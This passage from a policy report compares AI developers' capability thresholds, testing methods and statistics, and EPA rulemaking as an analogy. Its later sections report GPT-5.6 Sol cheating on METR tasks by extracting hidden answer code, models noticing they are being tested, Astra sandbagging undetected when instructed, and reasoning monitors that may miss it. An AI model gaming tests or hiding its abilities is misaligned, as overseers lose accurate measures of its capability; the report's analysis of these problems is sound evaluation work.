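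| The ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | The same kind of argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that can resist the leading state hackers |
| AI systems with enough access and cunning that their sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |

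Anthropic calls the sabotage threshold a "capability or usage threshold". A company could cross it without improving its model, just by relying on the model more and giving it access to more sensitive systems.

Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations because it sees a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. But Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. So its plans contain only what it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do. It says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, apart from some commitments that depend on what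 competitors do.

The recommended security rises steeply between the tiers for known and novel weapons, to roughly what the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic's own plan hardly changes, because it only extends existing protections to more uses. Anthropic also says it expects to keep meeting its recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though without guarantees, but it makes no such forecast for novel weapons. A model could therefore become able to help design something as deadly as COVID-19 without Anthropic being obliged to protect the model's weights much better than before.

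Anthropic's defence is strongest on honesty, because lighter duties weaken its incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The company admits that it had this incentive under its old policy. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, which fits this argument, although nobody can know whether it would have done so under the old rules.

Critics object that the tiers now depend too much on the company's own judgement. Anthropic labels its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds rest on impressions, and asks what number would put a model over CB-2. The policy gives no such number, but it does specify the attackers (a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities), the experts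 the model would replace (who number in the hundreds worldwide), and the baseline for comparison (a world with only the best AI models of 2023). These details leave less room for disagreement about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but a tester can't determine that from a score.

Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good safety argument, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether Anthropic's own arguments are adequate. The board and the trust that helps govern the company must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

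### Cyber attack, tier by tier

Companies' capability tiers differ most visibly on hacking. In the table, bold marks criteria that testers could check with an experiment, and italics mark those that need judgement. The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Tier | What the model can do | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove *existing bottlenecks* to large-scale hacking, by **automating whole operations** against *reasonably hardened* targets, or by **automating the discovery and exploitation** of *operationally relevant* flaws | Strong security for the model, and safeguards against misuse before release |
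| OpenAI, Critical | **Without human intervention**, find and exploit unknown flaws **of all severity levels** in *many hardened* and *critical* real-world systems; or plan and carry out *novel* attacks on *hardened* targets **given only a broad goal** | Safeguards during development too; no further development until OpenAI has specified what they must be |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Give *sufficient* help with *high-impact* attacks to cause *additional expected harm at severe scale* | Before general release, a written safety argument that a company committee accepts; security against opportunistic professional thieves |
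| Anthropic | No cyber tier in version 3.4 | None in the policy; the company chooses safeguards for each model |

Testers can observe whether a model finishes an attack without help, but they can't settle by experiment whether the target was "reasonably hardened". If the test network has up-to-date software but no staff watching for intruders, a bank's head of security might call it undefended, while the owner of a small dental practice might consider it well defended. The two could agree on every detail of the test and still put the model in different tiers. "Many" also requires a judgment. If a model breaks into 12 of 40 well-protected systems, OpenAI has to decide whether 12 is many, and the decision would be more convincing if OpenAI had made it before the test.

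Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. The cyber level is close to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. It doesn't go out of date when defences improve, since help from a model that was once dangerous may no longer be dangerous. But experiments alone can't show that a model has reached the level. Someone also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do, which brings back all the difficulties of estimating risk.

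OpenAI put a model in its Critical tier for the first time on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a Critical model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person ...". This description is slightly easier to satisfy than the framework's wording, because it drops the condition about all severity levels and could include a model that needs a person's help once or twice. OpenAI was probably simplifying for a general audience, but when a tier depends on wording like this, a company can shift the threshold slightly without changing the official text.

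Anthropic instead divides users and tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and goes directly only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Fable lets anyone look for flaws in source code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the November successor, blocks requests to write exploits or to test a system's defences by attacking it. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, answers the blocked requests instead.

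This arrangement suits hacking, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Under a single tier, Anthropic would have to treat a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang alike until somebody wrote exceptions. But without a tier, outsiders can't tell what increase in ability would oblige Anthropic to tighten its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and it may only have removed false alarms. Nobody can check that claim against the policy, because the policy has no cyber threshold.

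### A framework built on numbers

xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it has indicated it believes. The framework had no comparable number for hacking, although xAI planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks.

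Anyone with the questions can check these limits, which is an advantage over "reasonably hardened". But the limits measure a model's behaviour rather than its capability. A model that knows nothing about nerve agents and one that knows everything about them could both answer 4 per cent of the restricted questions, with very different consequences. In this report's terms, xAI's limit on answers therefore tests a safeguard.

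The limit is also weaker than it looks. If each rewording of a forbidden question has a 4 per cent chance of getting an answer, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 rewordings has a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one. Rewordings aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. The limit on dishonesty is even more lenient, since a model could lie in 49 per cent of the test cases and pass.

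Magic, a small developer of coding models, used a benchmark score only to decide when more testing was needed. Its 2024 policy said that once its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it would begin a full programme of expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. This was a sensible use of the benchmark, because a high score is only loosely related to danger.

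### The European rule on tiers

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must refer to model capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company may add other criteria to a tier, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk.

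Tiers defined by capabilities, rather than by actual damage, can apply before anyone gets hurt. If tiers must refer to capabilities, xAI's limit on answers probably wouldn't be enough by itself, although xAI signed this chapter. A measurable tier lets an outsider check the company's conclusion, and its definition doesn't have to include a number. OpenAI's High tier would be measurable if the company named ten test networks, described their defences, and said how many a model had to break into without help.

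The rule about an unreached tier affects OpenAI, which signed the code. Critical was the highest tier in its 2025 framework, and Astra has reached it in cyber attack, so OpenAI would need to add a higher tier to comply. Anthropic also signed the code but has no cyber threshold in its main policy. It says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents, so any cyber tiers it has for the code would have to be in those.

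A company could technically meet the rule by inventing a tier that nobody expects to reach, such as a model that can shut down every power grid on Earth. The code makes this harder by also requiring signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Regulators would see from an estimate of 2060 that the next tier was too far away to be useful.

### How many tiers, and how far apart

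OpenAI began in 2023 with four levels in each domain, from Low to Critical. In 2025 it cut these to two, keeping only the levels that required specific safeguards. Google DeepMind had one level for cyberattacks in its September 2025 framework, and Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons.

With more tiers, developers could strengthen safeguards in smaller steps, so less would depend on each decision. But testers must be able to tell the tiers apart. If each tier covered five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, the leading models would enter a new tier about every four months, and the index is too imprecise to reliably place a model in one. Each tier would also need its own safeguards, and developers can't invent new ones three times a year.

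Tiers can differ in kind or in degree. The tiers for known and novel weapons differ in kind because they concern help to different people. An undergraduate needs step-by-step guidance in a laboratory, while a well-funded team needs ideas that only a few hundred specialists could supply. A model could conceivably be good at the second kind of help and poor at the first, so models need not reach the two tiers in a fixed order. Anthropic gave a similar reason in March 2025 for dropping its commitment to define tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it had models at the level below. It wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

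OpenAI's cyber tiers differ mainly in degree. The higher tier involves "hardened" rather than "reasonably hardened" targets, and the model needs less help. This gives the tiers a natural order, but the exact boundary is harder to defend. A difference in kind is usually easier to recognise, but it leaves a wide gap between tiers. For example, a model could get far better at helping novices make known weapons without ever crossing the threshold for novel ones.

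A company that defines a higher tier early will sometimes get it wrong. In 2023 Anthropic made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a trigger for ASL-3. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards, and made that level a checkpoint for more testing instead. Waiting to define a tier's safeguards leaves less time to build them. OpenAI defined the Critical capability in 2025 but left the matching safeguards for later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company was then strengthening the security of its research environments, its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and its alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face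 breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute.

A developer can partly avoid both problems by deciding early what its safeguards must achieve and leaving the methods open. Anthropic's recommendations mostly take this form. For novel weapons, they specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop and roughly how hard those attackers would try, but not which controls to use. Engineers can start building towards that goal before they know which classifier or lock will work best.

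### Just below the line

Two models on either side of a tier boundary may be almost equally dangerous. Suppose safeguards become compulsory when a model completes a test attack in 30 per cent of attempts. A model that scores 29 per cent would not require them, but an attacker who used it twice would succeed at least once about half the time, if each attempt is independent.

When biologists are unsure which safety level a germ needs, they start with the stricter one. Laboratories handle a new germ closely related to those at biosafety level 4 at that level until they know enough to move it down. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had established that the model needed them. This approach is easiest when the stricter safeguards already exist, because a company that hasn't built them has to delay its model to be cautious.

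Google DeepMind's early warning tests use an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attack in 2025, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reportedly also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, presumably to follow abilities that deserve attention before they become critical.

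It is hard to decide how far below a dangerous level of capability the warning threshold should sit. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts improvements in efficiency as extra computation. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Under the EU code, companies must leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities or the model improves after testing, but they choose the margin's size.

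A boundary matters less if duties change little when a model crosses it. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. If that judgment was wrong, Anthropic's plan would have required ASL-3 protections for a wider range of biological work, much of which Fable's safeguards already covered. Duties change far more at OpenAI's Critical tier. Under the 2025 framework, a model just below that tier could stay in development with the safeguards for High, but once a model crossed it, development had to stop until OpenAI had specified stronger safeguards.

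## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers mainly use tests to determine which side of a tier boundary a model falls on. In a typical test, the developer describes a threat scenario, picks tasks to represent it, gets the model to perform as well as it can, scores the results, compares the scores with human performance, and decides whether the tier's safeguards apply. Every step involves choices that can change the verdict on the same model.

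### Threats and proxy tasks

A developer can't directly test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because the only conclusive test would be to have a novice make one. So it breaks the scenario into stages, asks specialists where people usually fail, and builds proxy tasks, which are harmless or purely written tasks that need similar skills.

Anthropic describes several tests for biological risk in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report released with the model in May 2025. In one, paid participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In others, the model worked through long virology tasks on its own or answered questions about laboratory work. Anthropic was unsure how gains on these tests translate into real danger, partly because specialists disagree about how much hands-on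 skill matters.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds, trials with volunteers are good for testing whether a model helps non-experts fix a failing experiment, while long conversations with specialists are better for testing whether it can come up with ideas for a weapon. The brief says that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of tests would.

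### Elicitation

The public version of a model refuses dangerous requests, and testing it would mostly measure its refusals, so developers also test a "helpful-only" version that they haven't trained to refuse. They give it tools such as web search and a computer to run programs on, and let it work for a long time.

A model's test results can depend heavily on how long it is allowed to work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks so that it can compare results from different years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. An attacker with enough money could let a model use more tokens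 than AISI's tests allow.

Elicitation can also fail by accident. In July 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and runs programs for its user. Partway through, the agent apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches, began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and scored lower than o3, an older OpenAI model, on the questions SecureBio was using at the time. SecureBio noticed because it had seen the agent work properly before. A tester who saw only the later scores might have concluded that the agent was less capable than o3.

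Testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has its refusals removed, can still underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic found that the finished Claude Opus 4 did better than the helpful-only versions on one of the virology tasks. For the other task, Anthropic reported the best performance across several versions of the model, which is sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

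### Scores and human baselines

Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 scored 45 per cent on average, but 81 per cent if Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic thought the average was the fairer measure, because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent credit for a hacking problem if it succeeded within 12 attempts, which is closer to what matters to an attacker.

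A model's score means little until testers compare it with human performance, and the conclusion depends on which human baseline they choose. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. The agent beat the 80th percentile score among PhD-level experts, which was 63 per cent, but did not beat the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80 per cent. The claim that it is "better than an expert" therefore holds only against the first baseline.

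Correcting a test can also move a model's score from above a human baseline to below it. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, and their median score was 42 per cent. It had earlier reported 43 per cent for o3, but that score fell below the scientists' median after OpenAI did more to remove questions the model might have seen in training.

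The baseline for uplift is what someone could do without the model. Companies disagree about how to define it, as they do for marginal risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's compares the model's help with that of other publicly available research and tools. The Frontier Model Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question.

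### Why a pass is easier to trust than a failure

A model that breaks into a well-built test network without help has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given too little time, a broken tool or poor instructions. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model couldn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

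When a model fails a test, the developer can learn more by finding out how much help it would have needed to pass. OpenAI had ChatGPT agent try to attack a simulated online shop. It failed when given only a goal or a rough plan, but usually succeeded when given part of the program needed for the attack. A later model that needed only the plan would be closer to the threshold, even though both models would score zero without help.

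Success isn't always conclusive either. A model may have seen the answer in training, or the task may be easier than the real thing.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model attempts an attack ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. Testers usually look for the largest p that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time:

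**(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26**

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, testers still can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate as high as about one in four. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who could try 20 times with that model would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

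| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 59 | Up to 5% |
| 0 of 299 | Up to 1% |

The rows with no successes give a one-sided 95 per cent limit, and the others a 95 per cent confidence interval.

The middle rows come from AISI's "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues use for their threshold. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

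The success rate doubled, but this is weak evidence that the model got better at this particular attack. If both versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same network also vary. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's post in May gives 3.

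Other evidence, such as success on the industrial system, indicates that the newer Mythos Preview was stronger. AISI can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A model that always stopped at step 31 would score zero on completed attacks, but its progress would still matter to anyone setting a threshold.

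More attempts would narrow the ranges, but AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each one, so 59 attempts could use nearly 6 billion. The models were still improving as they approached that limit, so AISI's figures probably understate what the models could do on this network with more tokens.

Repeated attempts on one network can't show how a model would do on a different one. The test network "The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. If a company's threshold refers to hardened targets, success on "The Last Ones" wouldn't show that a model had crossed it. AISI plans to build networks with active defences.

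### A trial in a real laboratory

In biology, the main doubt is whether a model that does well on written tests also helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

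The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. For each task they received a goal, such as keeping the cells alive through three rounds of growth, and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

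Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling.

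Other results suggest that AI gave modest help. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. The researchers also combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the most useful figure in the study, but they didn't plan this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

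The study also gives some reasons why strong benchmark scores didn't lead to success in the lab. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone do it. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, so with better training they might have made fuller use of the models' abilities.

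The trial provides much less evidence about newer models. Participants did most of their work with models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 only became available about two weeks before the end. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, even for the models they tested. Their figure for people without AI will stay useful for longer, because the success rate of a novice with a search engine shouldn't change quickly. But the researchers took six months after the last session to publish the results. At that pace, a trial like this will nearly always be about a model that its developer has already replaced.

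### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers have responded to these difficulties by putting safeguards in place when they can't show that a model is below a threshold, even without good evidence that the model has crossed it.

One example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. These were some of its results on tests for help with biological weapons:

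| Test | Level that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan for acquiring a weapon | Uplift of 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83%, best of five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72%, success within five attempts |
| Knowledge about weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of questions | 17 of 33 questions |
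| DNA designs that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |

A slightly different control score could have changed the verdict of the plan-writing trial. The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, with only eight to ten people in each group. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent, the uplift would have been about 2.9×, above the level Anthropic considered acceptable. The trial also couldn't have shown an uplift of 5×, because with a control score of 25 per cent, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced only 4×. A developer that sets a threshold as a ratio like this should check that its trial can produce a ratio that high.

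Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model was far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2 protections. But the company expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon, so it decided to have stronger safeguards ready for its next advanced model before they became necessary, and expected to improve them with use. It switched on classifiers that block a narrow range of help with biological weapons, offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and made the model's weights harder to steal, partly by requiring two people to approve certain actions. It reserved the right to return to the weaker safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

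At the same time, Anthropic ruled out the next level up, ASL-4, with much less testing. Part of its evidence came from one specialist, who talked with the model over two days and found it about as capable as its predecessor, which was far from that threshold. Less testing may be reasonable when a model is far from a threshold, but judging that distance requires knowing roughly where the threshold is.

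The trial by Hong and colleagues included Claude Opus 4, so in a sense it tested Anthropic's decision. Its estimate for a typical task was 1.42×, and even the top of its range was slightly below Anthropic's 2.8×. The two figures measure different things, since participants in the Hong trial did laboratory work instead of writing plans and didn't have to obtain their own materials. Still, the result gives some reason to think that Anthropic was cautious rather than late. The company couldn't have waited for the result, because it came out nine months after the model.

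OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High. The model was only slightly better than earlier ones, but those were already close to the threshold. OpenAI reasoned that a series of improvements, each too small to matter alone, could add up to crossing the threshold, which developers could miss if they compared each model only with the last.

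The outside evidence was mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that mostly needed a thorough literature search, the agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven specialists thought the agent could significantly help, mainly graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending potentially unsafe ones to experts for review.

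GPT-6 Astra began the same way, but OpenAI soon had stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and specialists' assessments, it "cannot rule out" that the model was at its Critical level for cyber attack. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and had monitors check the model's written reasoning whenever it acted on its own.

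By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by specialists, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

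These last results are the strongest in the three cases, because a model might answer an exam question from memory but can't have memorized a working attack on a flaw nobody knew about. An outside firm also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still had to judge whether attacks on a browser and an operating system were enough to show the ability its framework describes, but the remaining doubt was about the tier's wording and hardly at all about whether the model was dangerous.

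OpenAI released Astra two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Toxicologists also let weak evidence lead to more protection, but they calculate their allowance for doubt from the data, whereas no company has specified how much doubt is enough. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards can call ten failed attempts a clear result, while a more careful one can object that, at 95 per cent confidence, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. A standard could settle this in advance, for example by requiring safeguards unless the developer shows with 95 per cent confidence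 that the model completes a given attack less than 5 per cent of the time. The developer would then need about 59 attempts without a success.

### One model, three measurements

Scoring rules can matter more than sample size. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) measured its time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model a range of software tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance at tasks that take that person two hours.

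GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. It exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
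| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, or one working week, the model would be below it by METR's usual rule and above it by either of the other rules.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, and then this rule underestimates it. Leaving these attempts out avoids both underestimating the model and crediting it with an ability it hasn't shown, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the enormous interval. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong for measuring software engineering, but it would make more sense for a threshold about hacking, where finding a way round the rules is part of the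 skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress led it to conclude that the model wasn't at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This was probably right, but the argument has weaknesses. Although METR was an outside tester, it relied on OpenAI for the benchmark scores. A trend is also least helpful when a model has jumped ahead of it, which is the case testers most need to catch.

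METR acknowledges limits on its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those based on private information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

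All the calculations so far assume that a model tries equally hard whether or not someone is testing it. This assumption is becoming less safe. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which METR was evaluating it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports experiments in which the model, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests, or "sandbag", without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not reported that Astra sandbagged on its own initiative in the tests for dangerous abilities, but it couldn't count on its monitors to catch this if it happened.

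The same problem affects tests of how a model behaves. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and listed the model's awareness of being tested among the reasons. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would have to ask whether its behaviour had improved or it had become better at hiding misbehaviour.

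Regulators who set limits on perchlorate don't have this problem, since the chemical has the same effect on the thyroid whether or not anyone is measuring it. Volkswagen's software for passing emissions tests is the nearest case, but engineers wrote it deliberately, and investigators could find it and prove what it did. A model might learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no line of code to find.

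A binding limit is harder to apply when a model scores below it, because the model may be holding back. A regulator can rely on a score above the limit if nobody has leaked the answers, but to rely on a score below it, the regulator also needs reasons to believe that the model was trying. Having a second tester repeat the test doesn't help, since a model that is holding back will get the same low score. The developer could instead show, for instance, that further training on similar tasks doesn't suddenly raise the score, or that the model does no better on the same kind of work in ordinary use. METR argues that outside testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional test before release can't provide that access.

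## Stating the basis of a threshold and what it leaves out

Few people outside a developer can repeat its tests, so most have to judge a threshold by what the developer publishes about it. The developer largely decides what to publish. A US agency that sets an air quality limit has much less freedom, because Congress has specified what it must publish.

### The duty to publish reasons

For most federal rules, an agency only has to give a "concise general statement" of their basis and purpose. When EPA proposes an air quality standard, the Clean Air Act requires a fuller statement that summarises the factual data, the methods used to obtain and analyse them, and the main legal interpretations and policy considerations. If EPA departs from the recommendations of its outside scientific advisers in any important respect, it has to explain why.

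Before EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles in 2024, most of the advisers on the review favoured 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and a minority favoured 10 to 11. EPA chose 9.0. Anyone can see from the public record how far the advisers disagreed and which side EPA took.

The public then comments on the proposal. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, EPA must publish the final rule with a reply to every significant criticism and an explanation of any major changes. It can't rely on information it hasn't put in the docket, the public file for the rule. Opponents can ask a federal court to overturn a rule if its reasoning is unsound, so EPA's staff have to write for hostile readers.

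EPA also keeps its account of the science separate from the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* describes one document that summarises the science and another that sets out policy options. Outside advisers review both before the head of EPA proposes a limit. Someone who accepts the science but dislikes the limit can therefore see which step they disagree with.

### How EPA grades causal evidence

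People in cities with dirty air might have more heart attacks because of the air, or because more of them smoke. For each kind of harm, EPA's scientists have to decide how strong the evidence is that a pollutant causes it. EPA's *Preamble to the Integrated Science Assessments* (2026), which replaced a 2015 version in July, lists eight aspects of the evidence to consider, including whether independent studies agree, whether larger doses do more harm, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. EPA adapted the list from earlier work, notably a 1965 paper by the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. The scientists weigh all eight aspects together and don't just count the studies for and against.

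They then give the evidence one of five grades:

| Grade | What the evidence looks like | Example from EPA's assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Several high-quality studies by different groups, with chance and bias ruled out with reasonable confidence | Years of breathing fine particles, and early death |
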